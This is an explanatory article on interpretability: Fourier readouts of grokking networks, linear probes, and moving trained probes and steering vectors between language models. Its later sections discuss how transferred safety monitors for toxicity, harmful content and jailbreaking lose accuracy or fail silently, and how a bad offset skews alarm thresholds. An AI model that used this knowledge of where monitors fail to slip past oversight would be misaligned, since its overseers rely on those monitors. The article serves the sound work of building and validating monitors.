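The score is highest when c is the correct answer, but with p = 97 and k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. Adding a second circle with k = 10 widens the smallest gap from 0.002 to about 0.2, so a network benefits from using several frequencies. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that small transformers trained on modular addition learn such Fourier features.

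The sines and cosines of all frequencies form the task basis, because every function of n modulo p is a weighted sum of them. The Fourier transform calculates how much of each frequency the hidden states contain:

F_k = Σ h(n) · e^(−2πikn/p),

where the sum runs over all n, and the complex exponential combines a cosine and a sine.

### What a Fourier readout assumes

The transform above runs across inputs and treats each hidden coordinate separately, so a gauge change that replaces every h(n) with Dh(n) also replaces F_k with DF_k. An invertible D never maps a nonzero vector to zero, so no invertible D changes which frequencies are present. Only rotations preserve the power at each frequency, ‖F_k‖², because stretching a coordinate amplifies the frequencies it carries. By contrast, a gauge change can spoil a projection of a single hidden state onto a sine wave.

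The readout also needs the inputs in an order that depends on the task. For multiplication modulo 7, we can write the numbers 1 to 6 as powers of 3. The powers 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and the exponent is the number's discrete logarithm. Multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. So if we list the numbers by exponent, multiplication becomes a rotation.

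Suppose a neuron outputs +1 when the exponent is even and −1 when it is odd. Listed by exponent, its outputs are +, −, +, −, +, −, a wave with a single frequency. In the natural order 1 to 6, the same outputs are +, +, −, +, −, −. The Fourier transform of this sequence spreads the power over three frequencies, with shares of 22%, 67% and 11%, and the largest share is at a frequency that is absent when the outputs are listed by exponent.

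### The same activations in different orders

Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, measured how much the order matters in 60 small transformers (two layers, width 128) trained on multiplication modulo 59, 97 or 113. Such networks often grok, meaning they fit their training examples within a few hundred steps but answer new examples correctly only thousands of steps later. A Fourier readout might reveal the learned structure before then.

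Sivasankar averaged each first-MLP neuron's activation over all inputs with the same answer, then found the strongest frequency in the resulting profile. The score is the share of neurons whose strongest frequency is the most common one, rescaled so that it is 1 when all neurons have the same strongest frequency and about 0 at chance. Reordering the neurons is generally the only gauge change in a GELU layer, and it does not affect the score.

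Sivasankar calculated the score from the same profiles with the answers in discrete-log order, in natural order and in 20 random orders. The table shows when the score first reached 0.5, averaged over the runs that reached it.

| Prime | Discrete-log order | Natural order | Random orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 2,850 steps before grokking | 105 after | 645 after |
| 97 | 1,745 before | 789 after | 1,029 after |
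| 113 | 890 before | 1,511 after | 1,832 after |

Structure thus appeared roughly 2,400 to 3,000 steps earlier in discrete-log order than in natural order. The discrete-log score reached 0.5 before the natural-order score in all 60 networks, and in 59 of them when it had to stay there for 500 steps. Under the 500-step rule, the discrete-log score for the two smaller primes usually reached 0.5 after the network had memorised the training set but before it grokked (35 of 39 networks). For p = 113, this happened in only 12 of 20 networks.

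A fixed threshold of 0.5 favours the discrete-log order, partly because averaging over answers creates some structure even before training. At p = 97, 95% of untrained networks scored below 0.24 in discrete-log order and below 0.05 in natural order. A wrong order also limits the maximum score. An artificial layer in which every neuron used the same frequency scored 1 in discrete-log order but typically only 0.35 in natural order, so a perfectly organised layer could stay below 0.5 indefinitely.

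Sivasankar also set each threshold a fixed amount above the untrained level. The smallest rise, 0.10, gives the fairest comparison because a well-organised layer can reach the resulting thresholds with either ordering (0.34 and 0.15 at p = 97). At p = 97, the discrete-log score crossed its threshold before the natural-order score in 19 of 20 networks and never after it. At each of the other two primes, it was first in 16 of 20, and the natural-order score was first in four networks at p = 59 and two at p = 113. The discrete-log order seems to reveal the structure earlier, but the size of the lead in the table depends partly on the threshold.

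Across the nine tasks in the study, the time when early structure appeared only weakly predicted when a network would grok (rank correlation 0.18). Every network that grokked had first memorised its training set, so a signal that precedes grokking may reflect memorisation. The network's accuracy may also depend less on the measured layer than on other components. In one earlier network trained on modular addition, removing this layer lowered accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, while removing any other component lowered it by at least 88.

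The paper's first version, from June 2026, shows how a poor choice of readout can mislead. It reported a late signal on multiplication and concluded that early organisation was specific to addition. But the analysis had averaged activations over inputs with the same sum x + y, which is not the answer to a multiplication problem. Sivasankar has withdrawn that conclusion, along with a claim that the early structure causes grokking.

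### Other groups, and two exceptions

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations one can combine and undo. Every finite group has its own version of the Fourier basis, built from irreducible representations. These are the smallest sets of matrices that multiply the same way the group's operations combine. For modular addition, these matrices are single complex numbers, which give the sines and cosines.

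Sivasankar trained 20 networks on each of six groups and compared the group's own basis with an ordinary Fourier transform over a randomly ordered list of the operations. With the fixed threshold, structure appeared first in the group's basis in at least 19 of the 20 networks for every group. Sivasankar also tested equal rises above the untrained level, using five sizes of rise, each with and without the 500-step rule. The group's basis kept its advantage in all ten tests for four of the groups, including S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects.

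The advantage was statistically significant in seven of the ten tests for Z₅ × Z₅ (pairs of numbers added modulo 5) and in none for D₁₆ (the rotations and reflections of a regular 16-sided polygon). So there is no good evidence that the group's own basis reveals structure earlier for D₁₆.

Part of the reason is that the score leaves out one-dimensional representations whenever a group has larger ones. These components held about 49% of the power in the D₁₆ networks' profiles, compared with 15% in untrained networks. Neurons that share one real one-dimensional component have the same profile up to scale, so they have the same strongest frequency in any order. Including these components moved the results towards the group's basis, but not significantly.

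A supposedly wrong basis can also be nearly right. The dataset listed the pair (a, b) in Z₅ × Z₅ as number 5a + b, so a wave in b was also a wave along the list. An artificial layer built on one representation scored 1 both in this order and in the group's own basis. The dataset's order was a wrong basis only for S₅, where, under the fixed threshold, the group's basis came first in 19 networks and second in none.

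### Fourier peaks without a readable remainder

Even when the inputs are in the right order, a strong Fourier component does not guarantee that a linear probe will work. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the vectors that language models use to represent the number tokens 0 to 999. In every pretrained model they examined, the Fourier transform of these vectors across the numbers had peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. The Fourier transform of how often each number occurs in the training text has the same peaks.

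Fu and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict the remainder of each number after division by 2 or 10. They used models with roughly 230 to 320 million parameters, all trained on the same text. The table gives Cohen's κ, which is 0% at chance and 100% for perfect predictions.

| Architecture | Remainder after division by 2 | Remainder after division by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96% | 85% |
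| Gated DeltaNet | 95% | 78% |
| LSTM | near 0% | near 0% |
| LSTM with residual connections | 85% | 39% |

The LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, had more Fourier power at period 10 than the transformer. From the peaks alone, one would have concluded that it represented the last digit at least as well. The optimiser does not explain the LSTM's lower accuracy. Fu and colleagues trained it with AdamW, a variant of Adam, but the transformer and the Gated DeltaNet still reached 72% and 70% for division by 10 with the same optimiser. Residual (skip) connections recovered part of the missing accuracy.

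A one-dimensional example shows how the peak and the probe can disagree. Suppose a model represents the numbers 0 to 7 by the values

0, 1, 0.1, 1.1, 0.2, 1.2, 0.3, 1.3.

The even numbers lie between 0 and 0.3 and the odd ones between 1 and 1.3, so one threshold separates them. Now suppose the values are

0, 1, 1.5, 2.5, 3, 4, 4.5, 5.5.

The odd numbers still average 1 more than the even ones, so the power at period 2 is the same. But even and odd numbers now alternate along the line, and the best single threshold classifies only five of the eight correctly. As the list grows, its accuracy approaches 50%.

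Fu and colleagues explain the LSTM's failure this way, arguing that large variation among numbers that share a remainder hides the signal. They emphasise how uneven this variation is across directions, but that unevenness is gauge-dependent, since stretching the coordinates can remove it. Their better evidence is the largest ratio of between-class to within-class variance along any direction. No invertible linear change of coordinates alters this ratio, and it was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM than in the transformer. The probe results are less clear-cut. Ten-fold cross-validation left each probe with only 900 training numbers for 1,024 coordinates, so the scale of the coordinates could still have affected its predictions.

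In another test, Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random one, keeping each number as common as before. A transformer trained on this text had nearly the same Fourier peaks, but its probes performed at chance. The peaks can therefore come solely from how often each number appears, so they are weak evidence that a model has learned anything about arithmetic.

### The same architecture, trained on different sums

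The training task can matter as much as the architecture. Fu and colleagues trained transformers with the same architecture on addition, using numbers of up to nine digits in some runs and up to three in others. They fitted a circular probe, which maps each number's vector to a point on a circle and predicts the last digit from that point's angle. The probe reached 84% accuracy after nine-digit training and 11% after three-digit training. Chance accuracy is 10%.

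The likely cause is the way the model splits numbers into tokens. Each token holds up to three digits, so the model computes 123,456 + 700,700 in pieces. The last pieces, 456 and 700, add to 1,156, so the model must output 156 and carry 1. Each piece is an addition modulo 1,000, for which a circle is useful. In the three-digit task, each number is a single token and no sum exceeds 999, so the model never has to wrap around.

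The two tasks also differ in difficulty and the number of distinct examples. Another experiment, on six-digit addition, avoids this problem by changing only how numbers are split into tokens. The model learned readable remainders with three-digit tokens but not when most numbers were single tokens.

How an answer is split into tokens also determines which digits a probe can find partway through a calculation. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small transformers on three-digit addition and probed the hidden state at the equals sign. In models that wrote the answer as one token, a linear probe could read all three digits by the last layer. In models that wrote it one digit at a time, starting with the units, the probe could read only the units digit. Its accuracy on the tens and hundreds stayed near chance, although these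 models went on to write those digits almost perfectly.

How the models received the input numbers made little difference. A probe for the hundreds digit could succeed on one model and fail on another that adds equally well, because the second has not yet calculated that digit.

These results don't contradict the failure of Fu and colleagues' probes after three-digit training. Fu and colleagues probed the fixed vector for each number token, while Baeumel and colleagues probed a state the network had computed from both numbers.

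### Changing only the output head

A network's output head also affects whether a linear probe can read the answer. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* describes a two-layer transformer trained on division modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual linear output matrix. The MLP reached about 95% accuracy on new examples, while a linear probe trained on the same hidden states reached about 20%, compared with a chance level of about 1%.

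Applying an invertible matrix D to h cannot improve the best result a linear probe can achieve, because every linear probe on Dh has a counterpart on h with the same scores. If training found the best probe, 20% is therefore the limit in every linear coordinate system.

The failure also tells us something about how the hidden states are arranged. Suppose that all inputs with the answer c had hidden states near a common centre μ_c. We could then classify each state by its nearest centre, and the squared distance is

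‖h − μ_c‖² = ‖h‖² − 2μ_c·h + ‖μ_c‖².

‖h‖² is the same for every candidate answer, so comparing distances requires only a weighted sum of h and an offset for each answer. A linear probe can compute these and so find the nearest centre. Since the probe failed, the states cannot have formed one such cluster per answer, and the MLP must have done the final grouping.

A linear output matrix rules this out. If a network with such a matrix answers 95% of questions correctly, the matrix is already a linear probe with 95% accuracy. The network need not use circles, however, since separate clusters would also work. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* reports that some runs with the MLP head developed Fourier structure, and that the linear probe succeeded in exactly those runs. It does not report the number of runs, so the strength of this association is unclear.

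It also does not say in which order the Fourier analysis listed the numbers. Division becomes a rotation only when the numbers are in discrete-log order, so an analysis in natural order could have missed the rotation. However, a plot of the main principal components showed scattered points, whereas a single circle would have appeared as a ring in any order. Either way, the accuracies of 95% and 20% do not depend on the Fourier analysis.

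### Black and white, mine and theirs

Sometimes a linear probe fails because the researcher has chosen an awkward description of the property. In a well-known case, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to predict legal Othello moves from earlier moves, then tried to recover the board from its hidden states. Small neural networks worked well as probes, but linear probes for black, white and empty squares did poorly, which suggested that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

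Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) then trained linear probes to predict whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and these probes reached the 99% accuracy mentioned earlier. The model predicts moves for both players under the same rules, so "mine" and "theirs" are more useful for this than black and white.

The two descriptions differ by a multiplication. For an occupied square, let:

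- c be +1 for a black piece and −1 for a white one
- t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is
- m be +1 if the piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent

A black piece on white's turn has t = −1 and m = −1, and their product is +1, the value for black. The same rule holds in all four cases, so

c = m · t.

Suppose the hidden state encodes m and t linearly, and a probe reads the colour from the sign of αm + βt + γ. This score must be positive when m and t are both +1 and when they are both −1. Adding those two scores gives 2γ, so γ must be positive. The score must be negative when m and t differ, but those two scores also add up to 2γ, so γ must be negative, which is a contradiction.

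As in Lee and Kondor's test of whether two values are equal, no invertible matrix helps, but a degree-two probe can use the product m · t. Training one linear probe on black's turns and another on white's would also work, because t is constant within each group.

A linear probe cannot read the colour of a piece, but it can recognise an empty square under either description, and the colour probes' accuracy of 62 to 75% counts both kinds of square. Over a full game of 60 moves, about 46% of squares are empty on average. A probe that recognised all of these and guessed every colour would score about 73%.

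Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the model used the directions their probes had found. When they shifted the model's activations along one of these directions to change a piece from "mine" to "theirs", its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, which shows that later layers respond to this information.

### A circuit whose computation is known

In a trained network, we can only infer which variables the model uses. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) avoids this problem by using Tracr, which compiles a short program into a working transformer and labels its internal coordinates. Two of the compiled programs detect whether the current symbol is B and the previous one is A. Erramilli tried to predict this detector's value from two sets of coordinates.

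The full set includes a coordinate for the finished detector, so a weighted sum predicts the value perfectly (R² = 1). The restricted set includes only variables that exist before the detector, such as the previous and current symbols. A weighted sum of these explains only about half the variance, but adding products of pairs raises R² to 1. The product that matters is "previous symbol is A" times "current symbol is B".

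We can check the figure of one half by hand. Each symbol is A, B or C with equal probability, so the detector is on in 1/9 of cases and has variance 1/9 × 8/9 = 8/81. The best weighted sum gives each of the two conditions a weight of 1/3. Each condition has variance 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, so the sum has variance 2 × 1/9 × 2/9 = 4/81, which is half the detector's variance.

Erramilli also tested whether the output depends on the detector. Removing the detector's coordinates from the final residual stream eliminated the output's accuracy. Replacing them with a reconstruction from weighted sums gave an output R² of about 0.55, and including products in the reconstruction raised it to 1.

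In one of the programs, the reconstruction from weighted sums had an R² of 0.93 for the coordinates themselves. But it mostly captured the common case in which the pattern was absent, and it missed the rare positive cases that the output depended on. A researcher who checked only the reconstruction would have overestimated how much of the computation it explained.

Erramilli concludes that the same computation can look additive or interactive depending on the basis. But switching to the restricted set is not an invertible change of coordinates D, because that set leaves out the finished detector. As in Othello, a product is needed because of the variables the researcher chose.

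## Moving a trained probe to another model

Labelled examples of jailbreaks or toxic text take work to collect, and companies replace their models often, so a probe that still worked on the next model would be useful. The simplest approach is to reuse the probe's weights. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) tests this between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose hidden states both have 4,096 entries. The reused probes performed no better than chance.

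A random rotation would produce this result, because at this width it leaves the old weights almost perpendicular to the correct direction in the new model, with a typical cosine of 0.016. But any two unrelated coordinate systems would give the same result, so the failure does not show that a rotation relates these two models' coordinates.

### Independently trained copies

The case for a rotation is stronger when the two models have the same architecture. McCann compared nine copies of Pythia-70m that differed in their random starting weights. The hidden state has 512 entries. For eight pairs of copies, at seven points in the network, McCann ran both copies on the same text and calculated the rotation R that brings one set of hidden states closest to the other. This is called an orthogonal Procrustes fit. The distance of R from the identity matrix I follows from

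‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 · trace(R).

The trace is the sum of the cosines between each axis and the same axis after rotation. In a random rotation these cosines are small and nearly cancel, so the distance is about √(2d), or 32.00 for d = 512. McCann measured an average of 31.99. The eigenvalues of R were also statistically indistinguishable from those of random rotations.

The distance is a weak test by itself, because reordering the axes so that none stays in place also gives exactly √(2d). McCann checked for reordering separately and found that R was no closer to one than a random matrix would be. A bigger problem is that the fit always returns some rotation, and for two unrelated sets of hidden states that rotation would look random too. The randomness of R is therefore no evidence that R maps one copy onto the other. Testing that requires measuring how well a tool built on one copy works on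 another after the rotation.

McCann used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few learned directions. An autoencoder trained on the first copy had an explained variance between −2.11 and 0.75 on other copies, where a negative value is worse than guessing the mean. After the rotation, its explained variance was between 0.85 and 0.99.

The match is weaker than these numbers make it look. McCann also studied a much smaller transformer trained on sequences of brackets, where the autoencoders explained 0.94 to 0.98 of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the hidden states. A good reconstruction may therefore need little more than a matching covariance. A stricter test is whether each learned direction is active on the same inputs in both copies. On Pythia, the average correlation rose from at most 0.08 before the rotation to between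 0.25 and 0.44 after it. The rotation seems to explain part of the difference between copies but leaves much of it unexplained.

Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. Without any rotation, the output directions of autoencoders trained on different copies matched with an average cosine above 0.9 at intermediate layers. After a random rotation in 512 dimensions, even the best match among 4,096 candidates should have a cosine below 0.2. The autoencoders may have matched because they started from the same random weights and changed little during training.

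Coordinates can also change within a single training run. McCann tested this in only one layer of one Pythia run. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000, the rotation's distance from the identity was 16.81, which corresponds to an average cosine of 0.72 between an axis and its rotated version. An autoencoder from the earlier step did worse at the later step than guessing the mean, so a probe fitted early in training may also stop working.

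### Steering vectors and shared weights

The same problem affects steering vectors. People often make one by subtracting the average hidden state for one class of text from the average for another. McCann made three such vectors on one copy of the bracket model and added them, unchanged, to the hidden states of four other copies. All five copies had the same input and output weights, which McCann had frozen during training.

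Shared weights restrict the possible rotations. If two networks use the same output matrix W and differ by a rotation Q, their scores agree only if WQᵀ = W, so Q must leave every direction that W reads unchanged. In a language model whose output matrix has full rank, sharing W would leave no freedom at the last layer, by the linear-head theorem. The bracket model has fewer outputs than hidden coordinates, so some directions can still rotate. The three vectors behaved differently:

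- The vector for nesting depth, which the shared output weights read directly, had almost the same effect on the other copies (1.02 times the original).
- The vector that suppresses the "invalid sequence" signal needed about four times the strength.
- The vector that amplifies the signal for closing brackets had no effect on its own copy at low strength, but it cut accuracy on the others by 18 percentage points.

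McCann calls the closing-bracket vector's behaviour "inverted" transfer. Vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers behaved the same way on Pythia, where the copies shared no weights, changing the output of other copies 1.8 to 10 times as much as that of the original.

McCann did not show that the vectors pushed the other copies in the opposite direction, as the word "inverted" suggests. The Pythia experiment measured the change in output with KL divergence, which is never negative and so cannot distinguish a push towards positive sentiment from a push away from it. A random rotation would not be expected to reverse the effect consistently either, because the old vector is as likely to have a small positive cosine with the correct direction as a small negative one. The vectors probably put the other copies into unusual states and disrupted their predictions. McCann recommends rotating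 a vector by R before using it on another copy, but gives Pythia results only for uncorrected vectors.

### Alignment maps

An alignment map extends this correction to models that do not differ by a rotation. A researcher runs both models on the same unlabelled texts and fits a linear map between their hidden states. Let A be the old model, B the new one, and w·h_A + c the old probe. If the fitted map is h_A ≈ Mh_B + b, substituting it into the probe gives

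w·h_A + c ≈ (Mᵀw)·h_B + w·b + c.

Suppose a probe on model A computes w·h_A + c, and model B's activations predict A's through h_A ≈ Mh_B + b. Substituting this map into the probe gives a probe on B with weights Mᵀw and offset w·b + c. Moving a probe from A to B therefore uses a map from B's activations to A's. A steering vector needs a map in the opposite direction, h_B ≈ Nh_A + b′, under which adding δ to h_A corresponds to adding Nδ to h_B.

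For example, suppose models A and B have the same two coordinates, except that the second coordinate is ten times as large in B. The probe (1, 1) becomes (1, 0.1) in B, so that its output stays the same. The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (1, 10), because it is added to the activations and has to be scaled as they are. If the models differed only by a rotation, the probe and the steering vector would change in the same way.

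Least squares fits each output of a map separately, so Mᵀw is exactly the weight vector we would get by training a new probe on B to predict the old probe's scores on the same texts. This also holds for ridge regression with a fixed penalty. An alignment map needs no human labels because the old probe's scores serve as the labels, but the new probe therefore also learns the old one's mistakes.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested both rules on LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted the maps on 12,800 Wikipedia texts, then transferred probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment between every pair of models in both directions, for a total of twelve cases. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the new model's own probe. If the new model's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97, the transferred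 probe would score about 0.88 to 0.93.

AUROC makes the loss look small when the scores are near 1. When Sadeghi and Becker converted the results to the distance between the two classes in standard deviations, the transferred probes kept 65 to 79% of that distance. The steering vectors kept 44 to 93% of their effect. This was less than the probes kept in 11 of the 12 cases when the probes were measured by AUROC, and in 9 when they were measured by distance. Sadeghi and Becker describe this only as a tendency, since nine cases were inconclusive by the criteria they had set in advance. The maps may also account for part of the steering loss.

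The offset matters too. A Procrustes fit first subtracts each network's average hidden state, so the probe's offset must account for both averages. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) gives a correction for classifier weights, which for a probe with new weights w′ and average states μ_A and μ_B becomes

c′ = c + w·μ_A − w′·μ_B.

A researcher who forgets this correction will not notice the mistake from the AUROC, which depends only on the ranking of inputs. But a monitor that raises an alarm above a fixed score may then do so far too often or almost never.

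### Widths, sample size and the choice of texts

According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), Procrustes alignment needs paired inputs and hidden states of equal width, and the two models' states must be related by something close to a rotation. For models of different widths, *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) uses rectangular matrices with perpendicular rows of length 1, which align only a shared subspace. Ordinary regression also works for any two widths, but no linear map between different widths can preserve everything. If the old model has 4,096 coordinates and the new one has 3,584, a matrix M that maps new states to old ones has at least 512 independent directions w for which Mᵀw is zero. A probe along any of these directions, once moved to the new model, gives every input the same score.

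Two models can be aligned using different texts if the texts correspond. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026), researchers used translated sentences to align an English model with models trained separately on five other languages. They then rotated a hidden state that represented a fact, such as a country's capital, and inserted it into the other model. That model's answer changed as intended in 66 to 85% of cases, compared with 76 to 98% when the inserted state came from the same model.

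With too few texts, the map can fit its training data perfectly and still lose most directions. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) reports maps between five models, including the attention-free Mamba, with up to 2,048 × 2,048 parameters fitted on 128 inputs. For 70 to 97% of new inputs, the mapped state was closest to the correct one of 32 candidates (chance is about 3%). However, the usual least-squares solution discards any part of a hidden state that lies outside the span of the training inputs, and 128 inputs span at most 128 of 2,048 dimensions. The 32 candidates can be told apart without the other 1,920 dimensions, but a probe may depend on them.

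A ridge penalty limits overfitting, and *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) recommends one when paired samples are scarce. But the penalty also shrinks directions that vary little in the alignment texts. Suppose a direction in the new model corresponds exactly to one in the old model and has variance v. The ridge map multiplies it by v/(v + λ), where λ is the penalty per text. With λ = 1, a direction with variance 9 keeps 90% of its size, while one with variance 0.1 keeps only about 9%. If the alignment texts contain no insults, a toxicity direction may vary so little that the map almost removes it.

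Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained 48 to 70% of the variance on new neutral texts but only 13 to 47% on texts about truthfulness and sentiment. The probes still kept most of their performance, since a map only has to predict the probe's score, w·h_A, well, which it can do even if it predicts most of the hidden state badly.

### The probe-visible quotient

Lee and Kondor propose aligning only the directions that a set of existing probes uses. The method has five steps:

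1. Train k probes on the old model and stack their weights as the rows of a matrix P, with one column for each hidden coordinate.
2. Apply singular value decomposition, which writes P as UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions in the hidden space, and the singular values in Σ measure how strongly the probes respond to each one. Discard directions whose singular value is close to zero.
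3. For each input, calculate z = Vᵀh_A. This replaces several thousand numbers with at most k.
4. Run both models on the same unlabelled texts and use ridge regression to predict z from the new model's hidden states.
5. Rewrite each probe w as weights Vᵀw on z, and apply those weights to the predicted z.

For example, suppose a hidden state has three coordinates and the probes are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). Neither probe uses the third coordinate, so the method discards it. Two hidden states that differ only in that coordinate get the same scores from both probes, so the method treats them as the same point. Mathematicians call a space formed by merging points this way a quotient, and Lee and Kondor call this one the probe-visible quotient.

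The visible parts of two models provably correspond exactly, by a unique invertible linear map, if two conditions hold. First, for every probe on one model, some probe on the other must give each input the same score as the original probe does. Second, neither model may have a nonzero probe that gives every input a score of zero. The hidden states can have different widths. However, the first condition assumes that the new model has a matching linear probe for every old one, which a researcher without labels cannot know in advance.

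Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version, in which the alignment error is at most the mismatch between the two models' scores divided by the smallest singular value of the probe matrix P. This bound is weak when probes are nearly identical. For two probes of length 1, the smallest singular value is 1 if they are perpendicular but about 0.12 if they are 10 degrees apart, which makes the bound about eight times looser.

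### Transferring safety probes

Lee and Kondor first tested the method on artificial data. They embedded the same eight numbers in a "source" with 64 coordinates and a "target" with 128, then added as many as 56 dimensions of unrelated variation to each. They trained five probes on the source and aligned the source and target using 5,000 unlabelled pairs. With all 56 dimensions added, accuracy on new concepts within the span of the five probes was 99.1% for the quotient and 99.0% for a map of the full hidden state. Keeping only the largest principal components gave 57.3%, because those components mostly captured the unrelated variation.

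For a concept outside the span, the quotient scored 51.9%, about chance, while full alignment scored 98.9%. Lee and Kondor call the quotient's result a correct rejection. But both hidden states contained the concept, and the quotient rejected a probe that worked under full alignment.

They then transferred eleven probes from Qwen-2.5-7B to other language models without using labels from those models. The table gives the AUROC for five of the probes. The random model is a control with untrained weights.

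| Property | Qwen-7B (original) | Qwen-3B | Mistral-7B | Random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.820 | 0.512 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.772 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.669 | 0.522 |

On Mistral, the sentiment probe lost almost none of its above-chance AUROC, while the jailbreaking probe lost about two thirds. A user could not have predicted this from the original scores on Qwen-7B, which differ by only 0.001.

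The random model scored above chance on harmful content, with an AUROC of 0.632. An untrained transformer's hidden state still depends on the words in its input, so an alignment map can pick up words that go with harmful content. The random model's margin above chance was almost half of Mistral's, so Mistral's AUROC of 0.773 is weaker evidence of a shared representation than it would be if the random model had scored at chance.

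For toxicity and sentiment, the transferred probes did at least as well as probes trained from scratch on 500 labelled examples from the new model. These were the two best transfers to Mistral, so the result may not hold for other probes, such as the one for jailbreaking.

Lee and Kondor also used the transferred probes to choose the best of eight sampled answers to each prompt. The share of harmful prompts that received a substantive answer fell from 39.5% to 19.8% on Qwen-3B and from 73.8% to 58.4% on Mistral. With this selection, Qwen-3B refused 6% of harmless prompts and Mistral refused 5%.

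### Coverage and "silent failures"

The quotient discards any part of a probe that lies outside the span of the set. Lee and Kondor use the in-span fraction to measure how much remains, dividing the squared length of the part inside the span by the squared length of the whole probe. In the three-coordinate example, a new probe (0.6, 0, 0.8) has an in-span fraction of 0.36, because the method keeps the 0.6 and drops the 0.8.

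Lee and Kondor used a set of eight probes and tried to transfer probes for concepts outside it. The privacy-violation probe had an in-span fraction of only 0.014. On Mistral, it reached an AUROC of 0.677 through the quotient and 0.929 through full alignment. For toxicity and sentiment, which were in the set, the two methods gave identical scores to three decimals. This is expected from the equivalence with imitation, since both methods train the new model to reproduce the same scores from the old model. The quotient therefore did not improve transfer for probes in the set, and its contribution is the warning that probes outside the set may transfer poorly.

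Lee and Kondor count a concept as a "silent failure" if its in-span fraction is below 0.05 but full alignment reaches an AUROC of at least 0.75 on all three target models. Five of the 21 concepts were silent failures, a rate of 0.238 (95% interval 0.048 to 0.429). With a smaller set of five probes, the rate rose to 0.381 because fewer probes cover fewer concepts. Full alignment does not use the probe set, so it did not contribute to the rise.

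The name "silent failure" is misleading, because a concept counts as one only if its transfer succeeds. "Uncertified success" would be a more accurate name for the 5 concepts. Lee and Kondor are fairly concerned that a researcher without labels would have had no reason to trust the transfer beforehand. But the in-span fraction gives little reason either, because it compares a probe with other probes on the old model and uses no information about the new one. The jailbreaking probe belonged to the set of eleven, so it would have passed this test, but it reached only 0.669 on Mistral, which is closer to a real silent failure. The privacy probe would have failed the test, although it reached 0.929.

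A threshold of 0.05 will also flag most probes outside the set. Qwen-7B has 3,584 hidden coordinates, so with eight probes, a random direction has an expected in-span fraction of 8/3,584, or about 0.002. The privacy probe's fraction is well above that, but the probe is still almost perpendicular to the whole set.

The in-span fraction also depends on the choice of coordinates. If we make the third coordinate in the example ten times larger, the probe (0.6, 0, 0.8) becomes (0.6, 0, 0.08) and gives the same scores, but its in-span fraction rises from 0.36 to 0.98. Rotations and uniform scaling leave the fraction unchanged, so it is well defined within the residual stream of one RMSNorm transformer, but not under the affine changes that Lee and Kondor take as the relevant symmetry. A coordinate-independent alternative would be the share of variance in the new probe's scores that the other probes'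 scores can predict.

### Distances to shared examples

Bakker and Louizos describe each input by the angles between its hidden state and those of a few hundred anchor texts, so they don't need to fit a map between models. With 300 anchors, each input becomes 300 numbers in the same order for every model, whatever the model's width. To avoid choosing a layer, they join the hidden states from all layers before calculating the angles. A probe trained on these numbers can run on another model after that model processes the anchor texts once, without labels.

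Rotating the coordinates preserves these angles, as it does cosine similarities, but stretching individual coordinates does not. The method also assumes that separately trained models place inputs at similar angles to the anchors. The anchored probes transferred well between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, where the reused weights had failed.

Results on other tasks varied. Bakker and Louizos used labelled data from several models to choose the best source probe for each new model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the transferred probes matched probes trained on the new model at identifying correct answers, both with an AUROC of 0.962. On TruthfulQA they reached 0.731, compared with 0.891 for probes trained on the new model, largely because every transferred probe was near chance on Llama-3.2-3B. Transferred probes that predicted whether a model would solve a mathematics problem scored only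 0.52 to 0.53 on GPT-OSS-20B. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B scored about 0.785, so the information was present but the transferred probes could not use it.

### Labels and validation

Refitting a probe on the new model requires labels, but the old ones can sometimes be reused. Toxicity and sentiment are properties of the text, so a researcher who still has the labelled texts can run them through the new model and train a new probe. Transfer without labels is more useful when those texts are private or lost. It is also more useful when the label depends on the model's behaviour, such as whether its answer was correct, because refitting would require labelling the new model's answers.

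| Method | Labels for the new model | Main assumption | Checks before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refitting | Needed for training; old ones suffice for properties of the text | The new model's hidden state makes the property available to this kind of probe | Accuracy and alarm threshold on held-out labels |
| Full alignment | None for training | A linear map predicts the old probe's scores on the texts to be monitored | Accuracy and alarm threshold on labels for the new model |
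| Quotient alignment | None for training | The same, and the probe lies within the span of the set | The same, even if the in-span fraction is high |
| Anchor distances | None for training | Inputs have similar angles to the anchors in both models | Accuracy and alarm threshold on labels for the new model |

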